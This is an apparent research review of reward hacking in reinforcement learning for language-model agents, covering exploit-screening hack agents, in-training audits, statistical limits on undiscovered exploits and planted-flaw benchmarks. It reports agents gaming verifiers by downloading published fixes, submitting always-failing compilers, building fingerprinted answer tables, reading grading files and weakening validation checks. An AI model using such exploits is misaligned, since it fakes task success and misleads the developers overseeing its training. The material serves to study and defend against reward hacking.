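Experiments by the research group EleutherAI suggest that telling models to look for exploits makes a large difference to how quickly they learn to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has a different faulty verifier, and a secure verifier helps show whether a solution that passed was correct. Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, under ordinary reinforcement learning, but learned faster when the prompt told them to look for exploits.

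To test whether models can find unfamiliar exploits, the researchers trained them on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, both Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B found about 35 percent of the new ones. Without being asked, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. A trial run of Qwen with an ordinary prompt would have made the environment look much safer than it was.

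Even when asked, and with hints in the problem descriptions, the two models missed about two thirds of the new exploits. Training on examples mostly made them more reliable at exploits they could already find. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a similar limit in larger models. The researchers trained them on a wide range of hackable coding environments, some designed to make the exploits as varied as possible. In new environments, the models cheated readily but sometimes missed shortcuts that were obvious to the researchers.

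Some exploits are too rare to appear in a sample. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a way to estimate their probability. The researchers start the model's reasoning with a passage that encourages hacking, let the model continue, and then correct for how unlikely it was to write that passage on its own. If a model would write a certain opening once in 100,000 attempts and then hack half the time, that opening adds one in 200,000 to the estimate. Like the labels, this method assumes that a model will usually reason about an exploit before using it.

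### How much of this is curiosity?

The hack agents in the hacker-fixer loop receive no novelty bonus and are not trained during the search, so they do not learn to prefer unfamiliar situations. Their attempts vary because summaries of failed attempts help them avoid repeating themselves, and because repairs stop old exploits from earning reward.

A patch works much like the rule that Fuchs and colleagues used in ice hockey, where strategies similar to known ones earned no reward. People decided how similar two hockey shots had to be, while in the loop the range of blocked exploits depends on the patch. If the patch is too narrow, the hack agent can succeed again with a small variation, and the next round goes to the same flaw. If it is too broad, it blocks many untried exploits at once but may also reject honest solutions.

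Zeng and colleagues tested whether attacking again after each repair works better than collecting many exploits first and repairing once. For the single repair, the hack agent had 45 attempts to find up to 15 exploits in an unchanging environment before the fixer patched it. With the usual checks on the patch, Claude Opus 5 still exploited the repaired environment in 83.3 percent of attempts after reading the verifier, compared with 63.1 percent for the full loop. Removing those checks lowered the single-repair rate to 72.5 percent, but fewer legitimate solutions passed. The loop also made more repairs, so variety among the exploits may not explain the whole difference.

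The loop has no visit count, archive or similar record to show what it has left unexplored. If a hack agent fails three times, nothing records which parts of the verifier it never examined. The hack agent in *MiMo-V2.6* checks a list of known routes while looking for new ones, but the list doesn't show what remains unexplored either.

*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) notes that researchers have used explicit diversity search on language models mostly to find varied inputs that make a fixed model misbehave. The closest work on rewards is *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), in which Shihab and Afrin applied MAP-Elites, the grid method described earlier, to models that score each step of a mathematical solution.

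Their search starts from a correct solution and edits it so that the answer becomes wrong. An edit counts as an exploit if the score nevertheless goes up. The grid has 25 cells, for five kinds of edit and five amounts of changed text, and each cell keeps the edit that raises the score most. One kind adds plausible but empty "checking" steps. If a solution has k steps with an average score r̄, and the edit adds m steps with an average score ū, the overall average changes by

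m / (k + m) · (ū − r̄)

If the overall score is the average of the step scores, adding four steps that average 0.9 to four that average 0.7 raises it by 0.1. Added steps can never raise the overall score if it is the lowest step score. In one reward model, the search found 44 exploits when the step scores were averaged and only one when the lowest was used.

Training the reward model on the exploits cut their success rate from 14.8 percent to between 3.7 and 7.4 percent, but Shihab and Afrin attribute the drop to the training itself rather than to the diversity of the archive. They also caution against using the number of filled cells as a measure of safety. In a simulated grid where they knew every flaw, repairing 96 percent of the cells still left one flaw that was 62 percent as severe as the worst original flaw.

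Their method needs someone to define the kinds of edit in advance, which is easier for a mathematical solution than for an agent that can run any command. No published system seems to combine a hacker-fixer loop with a novelty bonus or an archive of this kind, so it is unknown whether either would find exploits that the loop alone misses.

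## Does screening catch what the trained agent later finds?

Unlike a learner, the attackers in the hardening experiments did not train on the tasks, so the real test of screening is to train a learner on the repaired environments and see which exploits it still finds. Few developers have reported both the search and the training run. Neither of the two main accounts includes a second learner trained on unrepaired environments for comparison.

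### A search that ended without an exploit

In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi describes training two language models on coding, office, design and security tasks. A recurring exploit in the coding tasks was to find a published fix instead of writing one. For example, when asked to correct an error message in the astronomy library Astropy, an agent downloaded a copy of the file that already contained the correction.

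Xiaomi's developers first removed build logs, leftover patches, caches and later Git history from the environments, and blocked network access to published fixes. They then gave a hack agent examples of earlier exploits and told it to look for any remaining exploits. It found many that the developers had not seen during training. They ran it again after each round of repairs, and it kept finding more weaknesses. They stopped when it could no longer find an exploit in any environment.

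During the final training runs, confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of *trajectories*, the recorded attempts at tasks. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 trajectories, so there were at most about 500 confirmed hacks per step. The developers kept auditing trajectories throughout because they expected the models to discover shortcuts that the search had missed.

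The low rate cannot be attributed to screening alone, because Xiaomi used several other defences at the same time. Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi trained the models on examples in which an agent notices that it is about to cheat and corrects itself. It also instructed them not to look up existing solutions. During training, a grading model inspected attempts at coding tasks and set the reward to zero when it confirmed that an agent had relied on a leaked or external answer. This penalty alone could have kept the rate low even if many exploits remained after screening.

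The rate also leaves out undetected hacks. For coding tasks outside a subset with high pass rates, the grader compared attempts only when some of the 16 had passed and others had failed, so it would have missed an exploit that worked all 16 times. A group of 16 passes would have had little effect on training, though, because the training method compares attempts within a group and normally discards groups with identical results.

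Another experiment suggests that the grader mattered. Xiaomi trained the smaller model on coding tasks with and without the grader. Without it, the model increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation checks and changed configuration settings to suit the tests. Removing leaked answers from an environment does not prevent these behaviors.

### Three hundred repairs during training

*Avalon-M1* describes a language model trained to work in groups, with a lead agent that could hire up to eight specialists. The developers audited the environments before training and every one to three days during it. Each later audit covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. The developers searched for commands that read grading files or downloaded code, and for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. For the three best sessions in each environment, they reconstructed what the agents had submitted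 and checked what it did.

The 305 fixes affected 114 of the project's environment repositories. Many of the fixes had nothing to do with exploits. *Avalon-M1* gives the counts below, which overlap. The last column follows from how each kind of fault works.

| Fault | Environments repaired | How a search before training might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback reveals answers or hidden tests | 60 | Compare all feedback with the known answers |
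| A constant answer earns much of the score | 16 | Submit constant answers |
| The agent passes the work to an existing program | 15 | Have a capable agent build a submission that does this |
| The agent can recover the solution from files or the network | 14 | Send in a hack agent like Xiaomi's |
| The reward favours passive play or extra tool calls | 11 | Test simple policies that do these things |
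| The submission contains a table of stored answers | 2 | Use a skilled attacker |
| Sessions crash or disappear | 49 | Run the environment under a realistic load |
| The grading is wrong or the task is broken | 34 | Run correct and incorrect solutions |
| Agents interfere with each other | 24 | Run several agents at once |

Some of these exploits required almost no skill. In one task, agents had to write a graphics driver that included a compiler, and 93 percent of the compiler's visible tests expected it to fail. A compiler that always failed earned about 80 percent of the score in each of the three best sessions. Those sessions scored between 0.71 and 0.76, while the best driver that didn't use an exploit scored 0.37. A script that submitted an always-failing compiler would have exposed the flaw before training.

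Another task asked agents to distinguish valid from invalid cryptographic data. Its designer had tried to rule out constant answers by multiplying two pass rates:

score = share of valid cases passed × share of invalid cases passed

An agent that calls everything valid gets 1 × 0 = 0, but one that flips a coin gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In a simulation, random guessing scored about 12,200 points, eight times as many as a partial reference solution. The developers fix such cases by adding the two shares and subtracting 1, which gives both agents zero on average.

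The table of stored answers took more skill to build. Agents had to write a C compiler, and they could see the test programs and use an existing compiler, gcc. To catch stored answers, the environment also graded submissions on altered copies of these programs, with different names and spacing. One agent ran gcc on the original programs and stored each output under a fingerprint that ignored names and spacing. Its table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best legitimate compiler. A less skilled tester might have tried an ordinary table, failed, and given the developers false confidence in their defence.

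*Avalon-M1* concludes that the learner is the most thorough auditor, because many kinds of flaw were first discovered in its sessions rather than in code review. This evidence against screening is weaker than it seems, because the paper does not describe a hack-agent search before training, and the learner may have found flaws that such a search would also have found. The developers also added many environments after training had begun, which the first audits could not have covered.

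One of the leaks came from Xiaomi's own published environments. In 519 of 2,698 coding tasks, the finished code was still on the main Git branch, where an agent could read it. *MiMo-V2.6* does not say whether the hack agent had examined the published tasks, so the leak may not mean that Xiaomi's search failed. Xiaomi may have released tasks that it never screened, or introduced the leak while preparing them for release.

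### Repairs that send the learner elsewhere

When developers closed one route to a solution, agents often turned to another. After the Avalon developers removed later Git history from OpenSWE, a collection of coding tasks, agents in 24 of 66 audited sessions downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The developers of another coding model removed the links from each project to its online copy, but late in training agents began trying to restore the links or download the project again.

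A second search after the first repair would probably have found these routes, since downloading a public project is an obvious thing to try. Blocking them without breaking the task can be harder. Some tasks need the network to install software, and the public service that supplies packages for the Go language also supplies later versions of the project the agent is supposed to repair. The Avalon developers therefore wrote rules that allow particular sites and addresses but block the task's project and copies of it.

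Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested how long such a cycle can last. They wrote 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations with known loopholes that authorities later closed. In one, a traveller earns reward for reaching a destination cheaply. The model proposed booking a cheaper ticket for a longer journey and getting off at the stopover, carrying only hand luggage because a checked suitcase would travel on to the final airport.

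The model writes a plan, and a second language model translates it into actions and calculates the outcome. After each round, the system turns every successful loophole into a written ban and adds it to the rules. Plans that break a ban get no reward. In five of the environments, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The best scores mostly came early, but the number of loopholes kept growing until the end. Some later plans reused an earlier trick, reworded to comply with the ban. The researchers attribute this to bans that addressed the visible scoring terms but not the underlying mechanism.

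The result is most relevant to environments where a language model judges answers against written criteria, because in the simulations language models wrote the bans and decided whether a plan had broken them. Rewording a plan could therefore be enough to get it past a ban. If a programmer moves an answer file out of the agent's reach, the agent can't get the file however it describes its plan.

### Can a weaker tester protect a stronger learner?

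Developers often screen with a cheaper or older model than the one they intend to train, which can miss exploits that appear only above a certain level of ability. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different abilities on faulty rewards. In a traffic simulation, the reward was the cars' average speed, although the designer wanted short journeys. Larger networks learned to keep cars from merging onto the motorway, which kept the traffic already there moving fast while other cars waited. In several environments, behaviour changed abruptly as ability increased and performance on the intended objective fell, so a tester below that threshold would have missed the problem.

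But those agents were only trying to increase their reward. Developers didn't tell them to look for flaws or let them study the reward's code, as they often do with hack agents. In Zeng and colleagues' hardening experiments, repairs made with a weaker model blocked most of Claude Opus 5's attacks, but Opus 5 had not been trained on the tasks.

Training can also matter when the tester and the learner start out equally capable. Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three searches that leave the model's weights unchanged, giving each the same number of attempts. The figures show the share of known loopholes that each method found:

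| Method | Real regulations | Invented regulations | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Repeated prompting, with bans after each round | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Many attempts in one batch, without bans | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |

Repeated prompting most resembles a hack agent working in repaired environments. On the real regulations, it found far fewer loopholes than the same model did when trained with reinforcement learning, so an untrained tester could have missed many that a trained copy would use. On the other two sets, where the researchers had planted the loopholes, training had no consistent advantage, and two of the untrained searches beat it in the fictional worlds. Liu and colleagues suggest that real rules contain several interacting weaknesses, so a learner has more to find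 after the first repair. Experiments with planted flaws might therefore make an untrained tester look better than it would be in practice.

Training can also refine an exploit in small steps. Researchers at Meta saw this with Gaia2, a set of tasks for digital assistants in which a language model judges parts of the agent's actions. During reinforcement learning, an agent began putting increasingly complicated code into text fields, and the judge wrongly accepted the results. An attacker with three attempts is unlikely to find such text, because each version becomes worth trying only after a simpler one has earned some reward.

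Testers could imitate this by training the hack agent too, though that would take more compute. Even then, the hack agent and the learner might discover different exploits, as separate training runs on Q\*bert did. A weak tester is most useful for flaws that take little skill to exploit, such as the always-failing compiler.

### Auditing while the learner trains

Auditing during training examines the learner's own behaviour, so developers don't have to guess what the learner will be able to do. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), IQuest Research's report on a language model for command-line work, combines this auditing with other defences. The developers clean each environment in advance, intercept forbidden commands during the run, and check the trajectories afterwards with rules and a language model. They exclude confirmed hacks from training and use them to write new blocking rules. When the system blocks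 a command, it notifies the agent, which can then continue the task honestly. *IQuest-Q1* reports no hack rate, so it is hard to judge how well these defences work.

An exploit can do more damage the later an audit catches it. Xiaomi's grader could remove the reward for an exploit before the trajectory changed the model. The Avalon audits ran every one to three days, so a new exploit could earn reward in many sessions before anyone repaired the environment.

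Checking during the run is also expensive. Grading accounted for 12.7 percent of the cost of reinforcement learning for Xiaomi's larger model, or about $330,000 of $2.6 million. The grading also ranked honest solutions by quality, so hack detection alone would cost less.

Catching most uses of an exploit may not be enough to discourage it. Suppose an exploit always passes the tests and the auditor catches it 90 percent of the time. If caught attempts get a reward of 0 and uncaught ones get 1, the exploit's average reward is 0.1. On a task that the learner solves honestly only 5 percent of the time, honest attempts average 0.05, so training still favours the exploit. The uses that escape detection are also likely to be the best disguised. Repairing the environment removes the incentive altogether, which is a reason to use audits to find flaws as well as to withhold reward.

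Mid-training repairs can do harm too. The Avalon developers had to fix 23 environments that blocked honest submissions or hid results. If an environment wrongly scores an honest solution zero, the learner trains on that zero as if the solution had failed. The developers therefore recommend measuring false alarms in real sessions before letting a new check affect the reward.

### Paying the learner to report flaws

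Another proposal is to reward the learner for reporting exploits during training. It could submit a report that the environment is faulty, and an accepted report would earn slightly more than passing the task, for example 1.1 instead of 1. In the labelling method described earlier, a model uses the exploit and adds a warning, whereas here it can report the flaw instead of using it.

The report must explain the exploit and include two almost identical submissions. Both should obviously fail the task, but only the one containing the exploit passes. Running both tests the exploit without relying on the model's explanation. A group of language models then checks whether the difference between the submissions matches the explanation, and a security specialist confirms the accepted reports and has the environment repaired.

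The bonus for reporting is small enough that, if a rejected report earned no reward, the judges would have to accept more than 91 percent of correct reports (1 / 1.1) for reporting to earn more reward on average than an exploit that nobody notices. The proposal therefore leaves an occasional rejected report unpunished and has the model try the task again without the option to report, while the judges watch for the exploit it described. If the model uses that exploit, the judges penalise it heavily and record the environment as faulty.

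Developers would also mix in two kinds of test environment. Some would be as secure as they could make them, so a report there would suggest the model reports too freely. Others would contain a known flaw, and a model that used it without reporting it would receive a severe penalty.

Nobody seems to have tested the scheme. It rewards the learner for looking for flaws, so if the bonus is easy to earn, the learner may look for flaws instead of doing the task. And, as with labelling, the learner can report only flaws it recognises. The scheme could still provide useful information during training, but it would not replace an independent check of what the verifier accepts.

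### What a controlled test would compare

An experiment could separate the effects of screening and auditing by training the same model four times, from the same starting point and on the same tasks:

| | Audits only record hacks | Audits remove the reward for hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original environments | Neither defence | Auditing alone |
| Screened and repaired environments | Screening alone | Both defences |

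Each condition needs its own learner. If one learner trained on both original and repaired environments, it could discover an exploit in an original environment and try it in a repaired one, which would make screening look less effective. Ideally, the researchers would repeat each condition several times, because chance affects which exploits a learner discovers. They would also have to leave the environments unchanged during each run.

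The main result would be the share of the learner's reward that came from exploits, as judged by a method that neither the hack agent nor the auditor had used. The researchers should also measure performance on secure tasks and count the honest solutions that the repaired verifiers reject.

Further runs could replace the hack agent with a weaker model, the learner's own starting model, or a copy of that model trained to hack. Giving each the same budget would show whether a stronger tester works better than more attempts by a cheaper one. Xiaomi has published a small 9-billion-parameter model, about 7,000 training tasks and the training software. Using these would cost much less than repeating Xiaomi's full run.

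Whenever the learner found an exploit in a screened environment, the researchers could rerun the original hack agent there with many more attempts. If the hack agent then found the exploit, the first search had been too short. If it still failed, they could describe the exploit to it and test whether it had the skill to carry it out or had only failed to think of it.

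## What does a search that finds nothing show?

Xiaomi's developers stopped screening when their hack agent could no longer find an exploit, and the hacker-fixer loop stops after three failed attacks in a row. Neither result proves that an environment has no exploits. A run of failures does give an easily calculated upper limit on how often the tester would succeed if it kept trying.

### From failed attempts to a limit

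Suppose that each attempt finds an exploit with the same probability p, and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

probability of at least one find = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.001, 100 attempts have only a 9.5 percent chance of finding the exploit, while 3,000 attempts have a 95 percent chance.

A tester who has found nothing can turn the formula round and ask how large p could be before so many failures would be surprising. With 5 percent as the cut-off:

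(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so after n failed attempts the tester can be 95 percent confident that p is below about 3/n. After 3,000 failures, this limit is 0.1 percent. After only three, the approximation is inaccurate, and the exact formula gives a limit of 63 percent. An exploit that works in half of all attacks would fail three times in a row one time in eight.

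A learner makes far more attempts than that. Xiaomi's training runs made about 25,000 per step. If a flaw in shared testing code gave every task an exploit with p = 0.001, about 25 attempts would hit it in the first step, even if the learner behaved like the tester. To show that such a learner would hit an exploit less than once on average in N attempts, the tester needs about 3N attempts that find no exploit.

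Pooling attempts from many tasks can hide a single task with a high p. If a tester makes three attempts at each of 1,000 tasks and finds nothing, the limit of 0.001 applies to the average p across those tasks. One task with p = 0.5 adds only 0.0005 to that average.

Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask first how thoroughly the trial looked for it. Searches for exploits need the same caution, because an agent may find an exploit that nobody recognises. If the test oracle catches only a share d of exploits, the limit rises to 3/(d · n). With the judging model that caught 44 percent of exploits from an agent's actions alone, the limit would be about 6.8/n.

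### Why the limit does not cover the learner

The probability p is specific to one tester, with its own prompt and habits. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) makes the same point about *fuzzing*, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. An estimate of the remaining risk holds only for the fuzzer used, or for an attacker with a similar one. If a phone app fails only when the battery is low, and the fuzzer cannot simulate a low battery, no number of runs will expose the fault.

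A learner also changes as it trains. Suppose an exploit takes five unusual steps, and an untrained agent takes each of them one time in ten. It will complete all five once in 100,000 attempts, so a search of 3,000 attempts has a 97 percent chance of missing the exploit. But if the first two steps each earn a little reward, training will make them routine, and the agent will then complete the other three by chance once in 1,000 attempts. Training has therefore raised the learner's p a hundredfold, even though the tester's limit was correct for the tester.

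Testers can at least check whether a search is still meeting new behaviour. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a method from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once:

probability that the next attempt shows something new ≈ things seen exactly once / attempts

A fuzzer ran on an image-processing library for a week without a crash. After 12 hours, 447 paths through the program had each occurred exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, so about one further input in 140,000 would take a new path. After 24 hours, the figure was one in 1.3 million. For crashes alone, the 3/n rule gives a tighter limit on the rate, but it doesn't measure whether more searching would reveal anything new.

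The estimate is less reliable for a search that adapts. Böhme's fuzzer built new inputs from earlier successful ones. Ten minutes into the run, his method predicted that coverage of the program's statements would rise from 70.5 to 71.7 percent in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3 percent. Reinforcement learning also adapts, and Pan and colleagues saw abrupt changes in more capable agents, which suggests that sudden changes in reinforcement learning can be just as hard to predict.

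### Exploring for every possible reward

One theoretical result comes closer to a guarantee. In *reward-free exploration*, an agent explores an environment before anyone has chosen a reward function. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm with four steps:

1. For each state and each moment in the episode, invent a reward that pays only for being in that state at that moment, and train policies to earn it.
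2. Play many episodes with policies drawn at random from this collection, and record every move.
3. Use the records to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.
4. When a reward function arrives, calculate a policy for it from these estimates, without playing any further.

With high probability, the policy's average return is within a chosen margin ε of the best possible. This holds for any number of reward functions, including ones an adversary picks after exploration ends.

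For a tester, this would be very useful. The calculation would show roughly what a perfect learner would do under the reward as written, and a person could check whether the designer wanted that. After repairing the reward, the team could repeat the calculation without exploring again. (A repair to the environment would make some of the records out of date.)

The guarantee applies to environments with a finite number of states S and actions A, and a fixed number of steps H in each episode. Leaving out smaller terms, the number of episodes needed grows as

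H⁵ · S² · A / ε²

Doubling the number of actions doubles the number of episodes needed, and doubling the number of states quadruples it. Jin and colleagues also proved that in the worst case, no algorithm can give this guarantee with fewer than about H² · S² · A / ε² episodes. Learning to maximise one known reward function takes fewer episodes by a factor of S. Later algorithms reduced the power of H, and *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites one that replaces S² with S · log N when there are only N reward functions.

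These numbers are manageable for a small puzzle but not for a large game. The map that Gordillo and colleagues built had about 25,000 reachable points. If the state were only the agent's position and there were ten actions, S² · A would be 6.25 billion. Running that many episodes of 3,000 steps each would take 20 years at ten episodes a second, which matches the 30,000 actions a second at Electronic Arts, even before counting the factors for H and ε. Adding 20 inventory items would multiply the number of states by about a million and the number of episodes by about a trillion. A typical game may be far easier than the worst case, but then we can't use the guarantee to work out how much exploration is enough. In a computer task, where the state includes every file and running program, an agent may never see the same state twice.

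The theory also caps the reward at 1 per step, so a search can ignore states that even the best policy almost never reaches, since they add little to the average return. This reasoning fails if a glitch gives 1,000 times the normal reward. The tester would have to divide all rewards by 1,000 to stay within the cap, and keeping the same accuracy for ordinary play would then take a million times as many episodes.

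Jin and colleagues left open how to extend their method to environments too large for a table of states. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) does so for environments whose rules depend linearly on a list of known features. According to *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020), the amount of exploration needed can then grow with the cube of the number of features instead of with the number of states. But the features must describe the environment accurately, including any bugs, which the designer doesn't yet know about.

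### A fault inside a visited cell

To make a large environment manageable, testers group similar states, and a search can visit every group without exposing a fault. Suppose a tester divides a floor into cells one metre wide. In one cell, the wall has a gap of 2 centimetres, and a character can get through it only at full speed, which agents happen to reach on one visit in 50. If an agent meets the wall at a random point, a visit exposes the fault with probability

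0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

Once agents have visited every cell 50 times, the map shows 100 percent coverage, but the chance that any agent has gone through the gap is only 1 − 0.9996⁵⁰, or about 2 percent.

Many more visits would reveal the gap, but the records might still understate how reliably an agent could use it. If they list only cells, they will show a 1 in 2,500 chance of getting through the wall. A policy calculated from those records would go round the wall because that chance is so small. A learner that senses its exact position and speed could learn to run through the gap every time.

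Böhme's fuzzer also groups similar paths, and he notes that one input in a group may be harmless while another exposes an error. He treats the inputs that expose errors as a separate group, but this requires an oracle that recognises the error.

### Almost every proxy reward is hackable

A tester might hope to prove that a reward function has no exploits at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show why this is nearly always impossible. Write J₁(π) for the average return of policy π under the proxy reward, and J₂(π) for its average return under the reward the designer really wants. The two rewards are *hackable* if, among the policies under consideration, there are two, π and π′, such that

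J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ increases the proxy reward but produces a worse outcome for the designer. In the racing task, circling scores higher than racing under the proxy, but the designer prefers racing, so this pair of policies is enough to make the reward hackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, there is no such conflict, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

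But suppose the robot can also randomize its choices. One policy always cleans only the attic, which earns 1 from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten, which earns 0.9 from the proxy and is worth 1.9 to the owner. The proxy now ranks the first policy higher, even though the second is worth more to the owner.

The main theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains some policy together with all slight variations of it, such as the set of all policies that may act at random. On such a set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's average return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each return increases fastest in one direction of change in those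 frequencies. If that direction differs between two reward functions, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, and the set contains a policy that makes this change.

Considering only policies that score almost as well as possible, or that hardly ever act at random, does not help, because these sets also contain slight variations. For a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition to the theorem about finite lists and proves that simulated worlds have a similar problem. If a simulation's rules differ from the real ones in a way that affects how policies rank, the simulation will almost always put some pair of policies in the wrong order when the set of policies is large.

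Finding no exploit therefore can't show that a proxy is unhackable, because it almost certainly is hackable. But the definition of hackability is very strict. It counts a pair of policies even if the designer barely cares about the difference between them, or if no learner would ever find them. It also counts policies that the designer would love and the proxy undervalues. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider unlikely. They stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking.

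A search still has to establish whether a learner is likely to reach a policy that scores well but does much worse for the designer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to this question. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if its best policy does worse than the reference policy under the true reward. In the racing task, the reference could be a plain driver who finishes in 60 steps. The policy that scores best under the proxy circles 50 times and finishes in 300 steps, so a designer who cares about speed would call this hacking. But a search returns only the best policy it has found, and a stronger learner might find one that scores higher.

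### Planting flaws to measure the tester

A search may find nothing because the environment is sound or because the tester is weak. Planting known flaws helps to distinguish the two. Suppose a team plants 20 flaws and the tester finds 15 of them, along with nine that nobody planted. Its catch rate is 75 percent, which suggests 12 unplanted flaws in all, three of them still hidden. If the tester instead finds all 20 planted flaws and no others, applying the 3/n reasoning in reverse gives a catch rate above 86 percent with 95 percent confidence. An empty result from that tester is some evidence that the environment is sound, at least for flaws like the planted ones.

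A test with planted flaws needs a way to detect when the tester uses one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds a small simulated file system to 21 text games. The file system holds planted flaws, such as a file containing the solution or source code that reveals a bug in the game. In the word game Wordle, for instance, the bug makes the game accept a guess that is too short and fill in the missing letters correctly. Software flags every use of a planted flaw, so nobody has to interpret the agent's behaviour.

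Grok 4.1 Fast opened the solution file in 56.3 percent of runs, and GPT-5.4 never did (newer models have replaced both). A team that screened the games with GPT-5.4 would have seen no such exploit, although every game contained one. The prompts told the models to follow the rules of the game but did not say how they could use the file system, so the figures reflect a model's willingness to use a flaw as well as its skill at finding one. A team can measure the share of flaws a hack agent catches by planting some and running the agent with its usual prompt and number of attempts.

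The experiments also show that attempts may not be independent. When models kept their memory over ten games of Wordle, they often needed several games to discover the flaw, and after using it once they nearly always used it again. Ten games with shared memory therefore give much less information about p than ten separate runs, though they may expose a flaw that single games would miss.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extended the method to 89 command-line tasks. A script copies each task's solution and tests into a folder that the agent can reach, and monitoring software records any access. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5 percent of the tasks with the ordinary prompt, and in 15.9 percent with a general warning to avoid unintended solutions. These are minimum rates of reward hacking, because the monitoring misses any exploit that the researchers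 did not plant.

A catch rate for one kind of flaw may not apply to another. Among four models that the researchers also ran on other tests, GLM-5.2 used the planted files most often but cheated least on a test of impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. Hidden flaws may also be harder to find than the ones people think to plant.

Planting one flaw per environment, as BugGym does, can be misleading too. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) found that language models tend to stop after reporting a few problems. In C programs, Qwen2.5-72B found 91 percent of security flaws when each file had one, but only 39 percent when each had nine. A tester's catch rate on single planted flaws could therefore be much higher than its catch rate in an environment that contains many.

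### Comparing two testers

Another estimate needs no planted flaws. Two testers search the same environment separately, and the team compares their lists. Suppose one finds 30 bugs and the other 24, with 18 on both lists. The second tester found 18 of the first one's 30, so its catch rate is about 60 percent. If its 24 bugs are 60 percent of the total, the total is 40:

estimated total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

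Together the testers know of 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 bugs, so about four remain.

Ecologists use this *capture-recapture* method to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count deaths when records are incomplete. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists its conditions. The total must not change between searches, the team must be able to tell when two reports describe the same case, and all cases must be equally easy to find. Most importantly, the sources must be independent, which here means that one tester finding a bug doesn't change the chance that the other finds it.

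Similar testers violate this condition. Two copies of one language model tend to try the same tricks and overlook the same flaws. If their lists had 22 bugs in common instead of 18, the estimated total would fall to about 33, and they would already have found 32. Their similarity would make the search look almost complete. Changing only the random seed may not help much, since most of the strategies from RAID's second experiment resembled those from its first.

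Even testers that work independently can share a blind spot. Imagine that the environment has 100 bugs, 60 of which neither tester can find. Of the remaining 40, one tester finds 75 percent and the other 60 percent. They will report about 30 and 24 bugs with 18 in common, as before, and the estimate will again be 40, because it includes only the bugs that these testers could have found.

Choosing very different testers reduces this problem but can cause the opposite error. If one tester explores walls and the other reads reward code, their lists might share only two bugs, and the formula would give 360. With no overlap, it gives no answer. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because it is impossible to tell from only two whether they depend on each other. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance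 Effectiveness* (2014) sets a minimum of four people for inspecting software documents. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) compares more elaborate versions of the formula, which allow some bugs to be harder to find and some testers to be better than others.

Exploits are also harder to match across reports than animals are. One agent might print the answer file and another might copy it. If the team counts these as the same exploit, the overlap grows and the estimated total shrinks. A sensible rule is to count two exploits as one if the same repair would block both.

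Research on computer security suggests that many flaws can remain after a search. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7 percent of privately held *zero-day* vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) each year. This low rate could mean that many flaws remain or that the searchers look in different places. The survey leaves open whether finding vulnerabilities ever depletes them.

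## Is an agent that hunts exploits itself a risk?

Screening gives better evidence when the tester is skilled and persistent, so developers have a reason to make hack agents as good at cheating as they can. They reward these agents for doing what the designer did not intend, or at least instruct them to do it. If training reinforces this, an agent may start to cheat in settings unrelated to the test, or misbehave in other ways. Even if the agent doesn't, a successful search produces a list of working exploits that would help anyone who wanted to use them.

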